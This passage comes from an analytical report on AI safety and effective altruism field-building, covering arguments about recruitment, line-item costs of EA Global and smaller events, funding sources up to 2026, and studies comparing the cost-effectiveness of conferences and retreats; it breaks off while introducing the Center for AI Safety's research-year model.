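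There may also be too few places for the people whom retreats inspire. Fellowships such as ERA in Cambridge already reject almost everyone who applies. If a programme with 30 places gets twice as many applications, it still trains 30 people. They may be slightly better, but many more students will have spent months preparing for a career they can't enter.

Supporters of recruitment answer that research posts are only part of the field. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that many projects need a founder or a couple of excellent employees. A commenter expected donors at Anthropic to give much more money to AI safety soon, which would leave a shortage of good people and projects to spend it on. These are better arguments for workshops for future managers, policy staff and founders than for sending more students towards the same research fellowships, though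 few undergraduates are ready to found an organisation.

Other commenters worried that recruits would arrive too late or end up making AI more powerful. One guessed that about half of those starting in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at AI research, but agreed that this argument applies much less to policy and communications. Another asked whether people should prefer direct work to recruitment if powerful AI is near. Someone replied that some university students had begun useful work within a year of getting involved.

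One commenter addressed the second worry by imagining 10,000 researchers improving AI's capabilities and 1,000 working on safety. Even if a programme sent 500 people to each side, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. According to another comment, eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. But the ratio may be the wrong measure. If the main danger is that powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to control it, 500 extra people speeding it up do harm however many go into safety.

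The most serious accusation in the thread was that early efforts to build a community around AI risk contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so might have done more harm than good. One defender replied that anyone who blames the community for these companies should also credit it with the whole movement to prevent catastrophes, without which the world would face the same risks less prepared.

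Bergal writes in an appendix that recruiters can misrepresent important ideas to a wide audience, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who go on to damage the field. Her example of harm from the wider community is Sam Bankman-Fried, a major effective altruist donor who was convicted of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. She still believes the benefits have far outweighed the harms, but calls this her best guess and does not set out the arguments against it. She encourages sceptics to judge each programme and its audience separately. As a rough test, a commenter suggested asking whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI, or puts them in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening.

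## What events cost and who pays

Events have cost from around $100 per person at an EA Summit to about $2,500 at the most expensive EA Globals. Most attendees don't see the full cost. They usually pay a small part of it, and philanthropists pay most of the rest.

### One conference, line by line

EA Global London 2023 drew about 1,500 people and cost £1.95 million, or roughly £1,300 each. CEA broke down the spending as follows.

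| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Catering | £739,680 | 38% |
| Venue | £532,918 | 27% |
| Audiovisual equipment and recording | £170,976 | 9% |
| Travel grants | £110,000 | 6% |
| Printing and signs | £106,658 | 5% |
| Production company's fee | £98,810 | 5% |
| Furniture hire | £33,611 | 2% |
| Other, such as Wi-Fi, radios and the meeting app | £161,317 | 8% |
| Total | £1,953,970 | 100% |

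These are direct costs only. CEA's salaries, software and office would add about 25%.

Catering and venue make up nearly two-thirds of the total, and it makes sense to treat them as one cost because most large venues insist on their own caterer and set a minimum spend on food. CEA suspects that venues keep the hire fee low and recover the money through catering, since customers may feel it is too late to switch by the time the food quote arrives. Large venues also need many staff, often stand empty, and face little competition. CEA knew of perhaps four places in the San Francisco Bay Area that could hold an EA Global of 1,500 people.

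The venue for CEA's 2023 event in Boston required it to spend at least $540,000 on food and drink. CEA expected to pay about $550,000 for three meals and a few snacks. Providing every breakfast, lunch and dinner would have cost around $1 million. CEA could not bring in cheaper food from elsewhere, because venues with a minimum spend only let guests bring their own if they have serious allergies.

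Smaller items are expensive too. Suppliers charged CEA $1,000 to hire one laptop for a week and about $1,000 a day for each audiovisual technician. The London venue was a listed building where the organisers couldn't stick anything to the walls, so they had to pay for free-standing signs.

University venues can be much cheaper, but usually only for organisers with a connection to the university. CEA got a lower price at UC Berkeley in 2016 because one of its staff was a student there. Another conference, with over 1,000 attendees, meets at Harvard every year and pays the internal rate because a Harvard group formally helps to organise it. Campuses are also less convenient for a meeting of 1,500, because they are often available only outside term and the rooms may be in several buildings ten minutes apart.

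Moving a conference to a cheaper city would reduce the organiser's bill but could increase everyone else's. One conference attendee gave the example of 300 people who could have commuted from home but would now have to travel. If each spent 12 hours travelling and valued an hour at $100, their lost time would be worth $360,000. Fares, hotels and meals at $1,000 each would add another $300,000. These figures are only illustrative, and people who have to travel anyway would save on hotels in the cheaper city. An event budget leaves out most of what attendees and their employers spend, so a lower budget doesn't always mean a lower total cost.

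### How CEA cut its costs

CEA's most expensive conference, in San Francisco in 2022, cost $3.6 million. The average gross cost per attendee at EA Global fell from about $2,000 in 2023 to about $1,600 in 2024.

Much of the saving came from London, where CEA moved to a hotel. Its spending on venue and catering there fell from $1.7 million to $800,000, or from roughly $1,130 to $570 a head. Attendance fell only from about 1,500 to 1,400. In Boston, CEA kept the same venue but stopped serving dinner on Saturday and Sunday, cut back on snacks and negotiated over the rest, which saved more than $260,000. It also dropped one stage and spent about $55,000 less on audiovisual services. A new employee took over much of the work that CEA had paid a production company to do.

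Costs fell further in 2025. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) gives the net cost of the 1,596-person conference as around $850 per attendee, after subtracting what attendees paid. The average for the three conferences in 2024 was about $1,300. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) report in *CEA is growing again* that all three EA Globals in 2025 cost CEA less per attendee than the year before, while the number of people attending at least one rose by 28%.

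Growth lowers the cost per attendee because many costs stay the same however many people come. The organisers of EAGxAmsterdam paid for professional advertising in 2025 and received 906 applications, up from 570. According to *EAGxAmsterdam 2025*, the cost per attendee fell from about €586 to €387, mainly because more people shared the cost of the venue, the equipment and the minimum catering order.

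For the same reason, an extra guest usually costs less than the average per guest. CEA has heard that some of the people it most wants at EA Global don't apply because they doubt they would gain enough to justify the expense. It tells them to leave that judgement to the organisers, who know what one more place costs.

### Regional conferences, summits and volunteers

EAGx conferences cost far less per person than EA Global. Their average net cost was about $845 per person in 2023 and $580 in 2024. Total budgets in 2024 and 2025 ranged from $70,000 to $280,000, including travel support and pay for four to six organisers, who together work up to 1,500 hours.

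The main reason seems to be size, since venues for 200 to 600 people are easier to find than venues for 1,500, and universities often have them. Cheaper cities such as Bangalore and Mexico City help, but CEA also supported conferences in more expensive cities, including Sydney and Copenhagen, in 2024. The Copenhagen team negotiated a 45% discount on its venue, worth about $93,000. Teams now post the same set of recording equipment from one conference to the next instead of hiring it each time.

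EA Summits are cheaper still, at $10,000 to $30,000 each. Li and colleagues count 1,095 attendees at the nine Summits of 2025, or about 120 at each, which implies roughly $80 to $250 a head. At this scale, a single student who can book a university room may change the projected cost by 30%, enough to decide whether CEA supports the event. Some organisers also work for less than the usual pay or for nothing. CEA says it doesn't want anyone to feel pressured to volunteer, but that its Summit budget is so limited that lower pay can decide whether an event goes ahead.

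Volunteers ran most of AI for Animals 2025, a conference on what AI means for animals and possibly conscious machines. It met at UC Berkeley on 1 and 2 March 2025 and cost about $74,000. Nearly 550 people took part, 250 of them in person. The cost was about $135 per participant, or $300 per in-person attendee. Registration fees brought in about $23,000, which reduced the net cost to around $200 per in-person attendee.

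The organisers got a large discount on the venue through a student group and bought lunches from a Thai restaurant. They scheduled the event a week after EA Global in the Bay Area, so people who had flown in for one could stay for the other. But their budget included several nights' accommodation for about 50 people, which EA Global doesn't normally provide.

About 35 volunteers helped. If each worked two eight-hour days, paying them $25 an hour would have added $14,000, or $56 per attendee. Paying the core organisers for their months of planning would have cost more. Unpaid work therefore explains part of the difference in cost from EA Global, but a cheap venue and plain food probably explain more.

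Retreat costs include beds as well as meals, and they vary widely. Some national and student groups in Europe have run retreats for €160 to €260 per person, not counting the organisers' time, while others have spent close to €1,500 per person.

### From one workshop to a whole programme

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, first paid for single FAR.AI events and later for much of FAR.AI's events programme. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures' records include a $166,500 grant to FAR.AI for a two-day workshop just before the 2023 NeurIPS conference.

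Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2024)* (2024) records a much larger grant in April 2024, of $1.8 million over two years, for events, outreach and other programmes meant to build and coordinate research on AI safety and governance. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025) records another $6.65 million over two years, granted a year later. The yearly rate rose from $900,000 to over $3.3 million. Long grants let an organiser hire permanent staff and book venues early, but they also make it harder for outsiders to work out what each workshop costs.

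FAR.AI's other backers include Schmidt Sciences (the science foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names both among the main supporters behind the commitments it received in 2025, which fund research as well as events.

Open Philanthropy also gave EA Netherlands $25,000 for a retreat of several days on AI safety. Arb Research received $70,000 in April 2025 for a four-day retreat with people who work on AI governance, according to Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research — AI Governance Retreat*, which copies the funder's records. In May, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative received $140,000 for a three-day conference with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, according to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*.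 Open Philanthropy has no standard amount for such projects, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*.

Student workshops can cost more per person than a large conference. If Open Philanthropy's $496,000 grant to the Global Challenges Project paid only for the six workshops planned for 2025, and 30 students came to each, the subsidy was about $2,750 per student. That is well above the cost of a place at EA Global, but the grant probably also covered salaries, which CEA's figures leave out.

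### Other places to ask

An organiser who needs only a few thousand dollars has several other options. The Long-Term Future Fund was for years one of the best known. EA Funds, which ran it, reports more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or around $42,000 each on average. That is enough for a small retreat but not for an EAGx.

The LTFF closed in August 2026. Its outgoing head explains in *Closing the LTFF* that several managers had work they considered more valuable, and that other funders now make many of the same kinds of grant. Some of the most promising grants were also legally awkward for CEA, EA Funds' parent organisation, because they went to individuals or companies. The LTFF's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million, and field-building is among the areas it funds. Its grants will typically be under $150,000. EA Funds argues that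 a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that many larger funders don't make grants that small.

BlueDot Impact now gives up to $20,000 for AI safety and biosecurity work, including events and travel, according to Manifund's list of the field's main donors, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The application takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average, whereas Coefficient Giving can take up to three months. A student group planning a weekend event for next month may therefore not hear from Coefficient Giving in time.

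Manifund lets anyone post a public proposal and ask donors to support it. One organiser asked for $5,000, about $310 per person, to bring 16 academics and policy specialists to New Zealand's first AI safety conference.

Other foundations pay for particular meetings. Manifund reports that the Future of Life Institute gave $1.95 million in 2025 to IASEAI, which runs the Paris conferences. The Packard Foundation, a large American foundation that funds many causes besides AI, has supported the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from different countries. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

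Governments have paid for five-day sandpits in other fields, but the government programmes in Manifund's list pay for AI safety research. Universities mostly contribute cheap rooms. In September 2026, Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, set aside $5 million for safety research, and researchers can spend some of it on attending conferences.

Companies that build AI could easily afford to sponsor a large conference. When someone suggested industry sponsorship for AI safety conferences in an online discussion of CEA's costs, another participant called it a pretty bad idea because of the conflict of interest. The participant was less worried about industry paying for research such as interpretability. Even if a sponsor censors nothing, an organiser who hopes for more money next year may hesitate to give the company's harshest critic the main stage. The same applies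 to a philanthropist's critics, but a philanthropist usually isn't selling the product under discussion.

### What attendees pay

In 2023 a standard ticket to EA Global cost about $200, while CEA spent around $1,500 per attendee. CEA planned to raise the ticket price, perhaps to $500, with discounts for students and people on low incomes.

Attendees contributed about $282,000 in 2023, or 4.7% of programme costs, and about $675,000 in 2024, or 16%. The share rose partly because CEA cut costs. At 2023 spending levels, the 2024 contributions would have covered only about 11%. Attendee contributions covered about 9% of the costs of EAGx conferences in 2024, up from 4%. AI for Animals charged attendees between $75 and $800, depending on what they could afford, and covered 31% of its costs.

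CEA subsidises tickets partly because people other than the ticket buyer benefit too. An experienced researcher may spend the weekend advising students and learn little herself, so charging her the full price would keep her away from the many people who came to meet her. The students may have the most to gain but be unable to afford a ticket. CEA's argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large the subsidy should be. Several attendees have asked what value CEA and its funder think they are paying for, and one felt nervous about accepting a subsidy without knowing.

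Higher prices would make CEA less dependent on donors and would show how much people value the event. But they could deter newcomers, who, unlike regular attendees, have to guess what they would get for $500. One attendee proposed a discount for first-timers. Another suggested that CEA ask people above a certain income to pay the full cost, without checking what they earn. Employers are probably the easiest source of money, since many companies would readily pay $1,000 for staff training.

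For some people, time is a bigger obstacle than the ticket price. A father of two said he missed the 2023 London conference partly because it would have taken a whole weekend, which mattered much more to him than a $200 difference in cost.

Small science fiction conventions run on much less money. They charge perhaps $60 to $120 and roughly break even, because they rely on volunteers, use cheap locations and provide little or no catering. CEA found that non-profit conferences often charge about $400 and are usually subsidized, while commercial ones charge $1,000 to $2,000. EA Global could probably cover its costs from ticket sales if it became a plainer event for people with jobs, but it would lose many of the students it now exists to help.

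### When the money comes from one place

FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its charitable arm had quickly become one of the largest funders of effective altruism and AI safety, and many people lost grants they were counting on.

Event organisers could not adjust quickly, because large venues are booked far in advance. CEA had booked the San Francisco Bay Area and London venues for 2023 before the collapse. It ran both conferences, which each cost close to $2 million or more, although much less funding was available that year. It booked the Boston venue after the collapse, and the head of EA Global later regretted not thinking harder about whether to go ahead.

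After FTX collapsed, engagement with most of the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) describes the aftermath as a possible threat to the movement's existence, and reports that reputational harm still deters some job applicants. Groups that had never taken FTX's money also suffered from the association. A scandal involving a single rich and prominent donor can damage a field's income and reputation at the same time.

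Open Philanthropy survived, and the field came to depend on it even more. In 2022, before the collapse, it had given Effective Ventures, CEA's parent charity, a grant to buy Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million. The house was meant to host workshops and retreats. An organisation with its own venue avoids hire fees and minimum catering orders, but it has to heat, staff and repair the building even when nobody is meeting there. It also gives up the return it could have earned by investing the purchase price. At 4%, £15 million would yield £600,000 a year, enough for about 30 grants the size of the one EA Netherlands received for its retreat.

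The purchase drew a lot of mockery because the movement was best known for urging people to give carefully. Effective Ventures later sold the house. Organizers who lose their funding can skip a conference for a year, but they have to keep paying for a building they own until they find a buyer.

CEA now lists "overdependence on a single funder" among the risks it wants to reduce. Independent money is hard to find because the same donors often finance different funds, so an organiser with grants from four funds may have only two donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds SFF, and Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026. Manifund puts Moskovitz's share of SFF's main round that year at $29.03 million out of $63.13 million, or 46%. BlueDot's small grants come from an organisation that received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. The LTFF once relied on Open Philanthropy's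 support, according to a statement on Longterm Wiki, and Asya Bergal chaired the fund while working at Open Philanthropy.

Having one large funder has advantages. Its staff see most of the field's proposals and can spot when two groups are planning the same event. Coefficient Giving also passes some applications on, and it says in one funding call that more than 20 other philanthropists are interested in hearing about its recommendations. This spreads the cost among more people, but if they all follow the same advice, an event that Coefficient Giving dislikes may still struggle to find money.

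### New donors in 2026

Several new funders appeared in 2026. The largest is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects it to give about $250 million to AI safety and related work in 2026, up from nothing in 2025. But by 1 November it had published neither a list of these grants nor a way to apply, so it is of little use yet to someone planning a retreat.

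In September the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund for individuals and young organisations. The fund takes applications at any time and aims to respond within 21 days. Lightcone Commons, announced in July, lets several donors get advice from the same evaluators, and expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. But much of that money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the remains of the LTFF, so it is mainly a new way of distributing existing donors' money.

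In July the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. Manifund's later figures still suggest that the field is coming to rely less on its main funder, Coefficient Giving, which accounts for about 72% of the listed donations for 2025 and 54% of those expected for 2026. These shares are rough, since many of the figures are guesses and some money appears twice. Coefficient Giving's share is falling even though its own spending is due to more than double, to about $1 billion.

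Ordinary donors have lost two familiar options. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) notes the end of the LTFF and the closing of Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. Someone with $500 to give can still support the Transformative AI Fund or a single project on Manifund, but that fund is new and, like most of the projects, has little track record to judge.

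Much more money may be coming from people who grew rich through AI. EA Funds cites an estimate that this wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what American philanthropists intend to give, across all causes. If even a small part of it reached AI safety, paying for a conference would no longer be difficult. But most of these donors would hold shares in a handful of AI companies, and a crash in those shares could lead them all to cut their giving at once. An organiser who signed a two-year venue contract relying on their pledges would be taking much the same risk that CEA took in 2022.

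## Measuring results: large conferences compared with small retreats

Organisers can get an event's cost from invoices, but they mostly have to ask attendees what it achieved, and the answers depend a good deal on what they ask and when.

### What organisers ask

CEA asks everyone who attends EA Global how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend it "to a friend or colleague with similar interests to your own". *A reflection on EA Global London* reports that the 2025 London conference scored 9.07, the highest for any EA Global, and that 523 of the 1,596 attendees answered. Sargent (2025), in *EA Summit*, reports 9.27 for a one-day event with 87 people at a country club in Santiago, Chile. *Report and data for EAGxAustralia 2023* gives 8.63 for a three-day conference in Melbourne.

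These scores are so close to the top of the scale that they are little help in comparing events. Someone who found a job and someone who had a pleasant weekend can both answer 10. The economists at CeMENT also gave almost full marks, long before the benefits to their careers appeared. An organiser could still take a low score as a sign that something had gone badly wrong.

CEA also counts connections, meaning people whom an attendee now feels comfortable asking for a favour, including people they already knew but would not have approached before. The organisers of EAGxCambridge call this CEA's main metric and estimate that their conference produced about 4,200 connections at around £53 ($67) each. The measure fits the search-cost explanation of why meetings help, because it counts people an attendee could now turn to.

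Hutton and Loughhead point out in *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective* that the total can count the same relationship twice. If two strangers meet and each would now ask the other for help, that makes two connections, so 4,200 connections could mean only 2,100 pairs. They think this is reasonable because some useful connections go one way. A student may feel able to ask a researcher for advice, for example, even if the researcher never needs anything from the student.

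A future employer and a friendly fellow student each count as one connection, even if the attendee never asks either for anything. An organiser who cared only about the number could also raise it by filling the timetable with speed meetings. Partly to avoid relying too much on metrics, Hutton and Loughhead's team set broad goals instead. Every two months, each member scored the team's progress on these goals from 1 to 5.

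Follow-up surveys give people time to act on what they heard. In early 2023 CEA surveyed about 500 people who had attended events three to eight months earlier. Rodriguez (2023), in *How do attendees get value from EA community-building events?*, sorted the written answers by type of benefit. Attendees mentioned learning about careers, causes and ideas more often than connections, even though the survey explicitly asked how connections had been useful. Counting only connections therefore misses much of what attendees say they gained. Rodriguez still leans towards organisers focusing on connections, because people can learn about careers online but have few other chances to meet.

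Choosing when to send a follow-up survey is hard. Some collaborations begin years after two people first meet, but CEA finds that after a few months many people no longer remember their conversations. CEA could survey everyone several times, but it might get fewer answers each time.

Finally, attendees estimate what would have happened without the event, and organisers estimate whether it would have gone ahead without CEA's money. Nobody can check these estimates. A grateful attendee may give the event too much credit, and an organiser who wants another grant has a reason to doubt that anyone else would have funded the event.

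### One conference, six months later

Two members of the Melbourne conference's organising committee, James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh, tried to measure its effect without asking anyone to judge it. Shortly before the conference in September 2023, they asked attendees about their attitudes and recent behaviour, such as how much they had donated and when they had last applied for a job at an effective altruism organisation. About six months later, they asked the same questions again. They also surveyed people who had not attended, mostly from the conference's mailing list, so they could subtract any change that affected both groups.

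Seventy-eight people completed both surveys. Attendees and non-attendees changed by significantly different amounts on only one of the 20 numerical measures, donations, which fell among non-attendees. Fodor and Tidmarsh attribute this to the Australian tax year, which ends in June, so the first survey included people's annual donations and the second did not. On most measures, they could rule out an effect larger than about 20%.

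One survey question asked how many people in the movement respondents knew well enough to ask a favour, which is nearly CEA's definition of a connection. Attendees started with 12.9 on average and reported making 7.31 new connections each at the conference. This should have raised the number to about 20 if all the new connections lasted and attendees kept their existing ones. Six months later, the number had not increased significantly. New contacts may replace old ones, or people may be too optimistic about new acquaintances right after a conference. Respondents may also be bad at estimating such numbers (one answered 200 in the first survey and 100 in the second).

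The study was too small to rule out modest benefits. A researcher calculated that, with 38 people in one group and 40 in the other, it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of about the size Fodor and Tidmarsh were looking for. About 200 people in each group would raise the chance to 80%. The groups were also quite different to begin with. Non-attendees had fewer friends in the movement and gave more money, probably because they included more professionals and fewer students.

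Some attendees may already have been doing as much as they could. If a conference completely changes the career of one attendee in 50, a sample of 38 has a 46% chance of not including any such person. CEA replied that the result was useful and admitted that it often claims its events change people's behaviour. But it said that it mainly aims for concrete changes of plan, and that much of the value probably comes from a few cases.

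### CEA's comparison of conferences and retreats

In 2023 CEA used its survey of about 500 people to compare EAGx conferences with small retreats, both of which it had supported in the second half of 2022. The retreats were usually meant to strengthen the effective altruism community. CEA has since closed the grant programme that paid for the retreats.

CEA first compared costs. Including staff and organiser time, five EAGx conferences with 3,568 attendees cost about $3.14 million, and seven retreats with 129 attendees cost about $203,000. The retreats cost nearly twice as much per attendee.

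CEA then estimated the number of connections at each event from the survey at the end and the follow-up months later. The averages were almost the same, at 7.1 per person for the conferences and 6.8 for the retreats.

It then reduced these totals to allow for events that would have gone ahead without its support. From the organisers' answers, it estimated that about 16% of the conferences' value and 35% of the retreats' value would have existed anyway. This left about 20,667 connections from the conferences and 655 from the retreats. Dividing the costs by these numbers gives $152 per connection for the conferences and $310 for the retreats.

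| | Five EAGx events | Seven retreats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $880 | $1,573 | 1.8 |
| Connections per person, as reported | 7.1 | 6.8 | – |
| Cost per connection, adjusted | $152 | $310 | 2.0 |
| Cost per "impactful" connection, adjusted | $378 | $797 | 2.1 |
| Cost per impact point, adjusted | $1,219 | $1,711 | 1.4 |

An "impactful" connection was one that attendees thought might help them have more impact, for example by leading to a job or a collaboration. The impact points came from scoring attendees' written answers. Starting a project in a cause that effective altruists prioritise scored 50 points. Getting a job, internship or full-time grant at a suitable organisation scored 20, and moving one's work into one of these causes scored 10. Meeting someone the attendee intended to work with later scored 5, and meeting someone who inspired them to take an opportunity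 or a cause more seriously scored 1. CEA reduced each score to account for what the attendee estimated would have happened otherwise, then scaled up the totals to cover everyone at the event.

One attendee at a conference in Singapore said that without it they would never have received funding for independent research on AI alignment or had the courage to apply to MATS. That answer received one of the highest scores, while "I met a like-minded EA" received zero. At each event, the three highest-scoring answers accounted for 20 to 55% of the points. This fits the belief that a few people get most of the benefit, but the scoring scale, on which one answer can be worth 50 times another, was likely to produce that pattern anyway.

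One of the five conferences was virtual and cost about $50 to $80 per person. Its attendees reported 3.7 connections each, compared with 7.8 at the in-person EAGx conferences, and scored 0.4 points each instead of 1.1. But it cost so little that it was easily the most cost-effective event of the half-year. Including it also makes the conferences look better as a group, since the in-person ones must have cost more than $880 per person on average.

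The analyst at CEA weighted the two connection measures at 40% and 20% and the impact points at 40%, and concluded that the conferences were about 1.8 times as cost-effective as the retreats. The retreats also cost almost exactly that many times as much per person, so attendees seemed to gain about as much from either kind of event.

The analyst was about 75% confident that EAGx events were more cost-effective than community-building retreats. The plausible range for the ratio of EAGx cost-effectiveness to retreat cost-effectiveness was 0.7 to 3, where a value below 1 favours retreats. The analyst did not apply this conclusion to retreats meant to reach an agreement or build close relationships within a small group, and advised against judging those by connections made.

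### Testing the result

The result for impact points depends heavily on a few answers. At a reader's suggestion, CEA capped scores at 5, which changed 18 answers. The cost per point rose to $1,639 for conferences. For retreats it was $1,724, which differed slightly from the earlier figure only because exchange rates had changed. The gap between conferences and retreats shrank from 40% to 5%.

All 18 high-scoring answers came from conference attendees, but so did about 90% of the survey responses, and only about 50 responses came from retreats. About 4% of conference answers were high scores. At that rate, 50 retreat answers would include two high scores on average, and would include none about 13% of the time by chance. If one retreat guest had reported starting a project entirely because of the retreat, scaling up that answer would have cut the retreats' cost per point to around $1,000,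 less than the conferences' original $1,219.

The retreats in the sample were also unusually expensive. EA Netherlands had run four weekend retreats since February 2022 and had cost figures for the first three. The most expensive of these cost €260 per person. Attendees across all four reported an average of 4.6 connections, about a third fewer than at CEA's retreats. Dividing €260 by 4.6 gives about €57, or $62, per connection, without any counterfactual adjustment. The same calculation gives $124 for the 2022 EAGx events and $231 for CEA's retreats, so a cheap retreat can cost less per connection than either.

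| Event | Cost per person | Connections per person | Unadjusted cost per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA-supported retreats, 2022 | $1,573 | 6.8 | $231 |
| EAGx events, 2022 | $880 | 7.1 | $124 |
| EAGxAustralia 2023 | about $460 | 7.31 | $63 |
| Dutch retreats, 2022–23 | €260 at most | 4.6 | €57 ($62) |
| EAGxAmsterdam 2025 | €387 | 10 | €39 ($45) |
| EAGx virtual conference, 2022 | $50–80 | 3.7 | $14–22 |

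If 35% of the Dutch retreats' value would also have existed without funding, their cost per connection rises to about $95, still below the $152 for the EAGx events. But the €260 leaves out the time EA Netherlands spent organising, which CEA's figures include, and participants paid for their own travel. At $30 an hour, about 5.7 hours of organising per participant, or roughly 140 hours for a retreat of 25 people, would make the two costs per connection equal. Hutton and Loughhead's team spent around 1,580 hours on a conference for 242 people, or 6.5 hours per person. A Dutch retreat that needed as much work per person would cost about the same per connection as the EAGx events.

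Conferences have also become cheaper. According to *EAGxAmsterdam 2025*, attendees at the Amsterdam conference in December 2025 reported 10 connections each, which puts the conference well ahead of the earlier Dutch retreats. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how well organisers control costs.

CEA's counterfactual adjustment reduced the retreats' value by 35% because other funders might have paid for them, not because attendees got less out of them. This adjustment makes sense when CEA decides where to spend its own money, but if every funder made it, each could undervalue a good retreat because the others existed. Treating all the events as equally likely to go ahead reduces the conferences' advantage from 1.8 to about 1.5.

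### The argument over community retreats

*Against (most) community retreats (FBB #12)*, written after CEA began supporting one-day EA Summits, argues that most groups should stop spending money on retreats. It was written by someone who has organised many retreats and loves them. A typical retreat reaches about 20 people, often with their travel paid for, whereas a summit can reach 60 to 200 in a day. Local groups also find it awkward to turn their own members away, so only a couple of the guests may be likely to move into an important job. The argument doesn't apply to retreats for an organisation's staff, for policymakers or donors, or for highly selected young people.

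Commenters objected that this relied on CEA's expensive sample. *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats* (Farestvedt, 2024) covers 15 retreats run by student and local groups with money from a separate CEA fund. The median university retreat had 15 guests and received $2,061, while the median city or national retreat had 29 guests and received $6,202. One commenter calculated that this came to about $137 and $214 per person. Another had just organised a retreat in France for 65 people at €156 each, including the organiser's own time.

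Farestvedt's figures are rough. They cover only what CEA paid, and 40% of the groups also charged a fee. Dividing one median by another does not give the median cost per person. Farestvedt also reports an average grant of $2,755 for national retreats, less than half the median, which is strange because a few very large grants should pull the average up. Even if the figures are wrong by a factor of two, these retreats would still be far cheaper than the ones CEA compared with conferences.

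Local retreats may even cost no more per attendee than one-day summits. Sargent's in Santiago cost $195 per attendee, between Farestvedt's two figures. A group choosing between the two may therefore find that a summit reaches more people but costs no less per person. Attendees who travel to a summit may also need to pay for two hotel nights, as one commenter noted, so a retreat could reasonably charge them a higher fee.

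The two sides also disagree about how much it matters to know people well. At the retreats Farestvedt studied, most guests had already met, and they most valued getting to know each other better. Farestvedt reasons that friends feel at home in a group, people who feel at home stay involved, and those who stay are more likely to do something useful. CEA's measure would miss much of this, because turning an acquaintance into a close friend adds at most one connection, or none if the two could already ask each other for favours. A retreat's size also limits how many connections a guest can make. CEA's seven retreats averaged 18 people, and at a retreat of that size each guest could make at most 17 connections with the others.

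The critic accepts that retreats create deeper friendships, but thinks these matter only if they help people into valuable careers. The critic also thinks the success stories from retreats could equally have come from larger events. Farestvedt's best examples include a person hired by an AI safety organisation after a retreat in Hungary and a new AI safety group that began at a retreat in the American Midwest. Conferences have produced similar stories. However, Farestvedt relied on interviews with 11 organisers and four attendees, and on feedback mostly collected on the last day, so benefits that take years to appear would be missing.

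Perhaps groups shouldn't have to choose between retreats and conferences. One commenter described a newcomer who is too intimidated to approach senior people at a conference. A retreat would give her the confidence but not the contacts, so neither event alone would change her career, but the two together might. If retreats and conferences are what economists call complements, meaning that having both is worth more than the sum of what each is worth alone, then comparing their separate costs per connection undervalues both.

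The critic replied that there are cheaper ways to encourage such a person, and that few groups can afford two events close together. If the events are a year apart, the critic argued, the enthusiasm from the first will have faded before the second. The commenter admitted that the evidence that conferences and retreats complement each other was about five anecdotes. The CEA analyst agreed that the events in the sample had been expensive, but still thought that outcomes per person were often similar. The analyst recommended larger events for helping many people whom the organisers don't know well, and retreats for a smaller group whose needs they understand.

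### Admitting people by lottery

Several people have proposed settling these questions by randomising admission. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest taking about 60 borderline applicants to a large conference, admitting half at random, and paying both groups to answer a survey six months later.

A lottery of sixty people would be smaller than the Melbourne study, and CEA would have to pool seven such lotteries to reach about 400 people. Borderline applicants may also gain either more or less than typical ones. A lottery among all accepted applicants would avoid that problem but could exclude speakers and volunteers. One attendee worried that arbitrary rejections would drive committed people away, while another attendee thought good evidence would be worth that loss.

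The commenter who argued that retreats and conferences complement each other proposed admitting people to retreats by a lottery like CeMENT's and combining the results of many retreats. Organisers could then follow both those admitted and those turned away through later conferences, to see whether people who had been to a retreat gained more from a conference. The critic liked the idea but doubted that the numbers would be large enough. With 15 guests per university retreat, admitting 200 people would take 13 or 14 retreats, each with twice as many suitable applicants as places. Most university groups take everyone who is active, so they have no one to turn away.

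The proposer accepted that a small trial might give only suggestive evidence. It could still be useful if organisers agreed in advance to ask the same few questions, because later trials could then add to the evidence.

### The Center for AI Safety's model

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, instead estimated how much useful research an event would lead to. It commissioned models to help it choose between field-building programmes, though it does not necessarily endorse every number in them. Its *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies one of these models to a workshop, an evening social and a prize competition, all at NeurIPS.

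The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to AI safety as research on adversarial robustness, which tries to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. A more relevant topic counts for more and a less relevant one for less. For each participant, the model adds up the following over a 60-year career:

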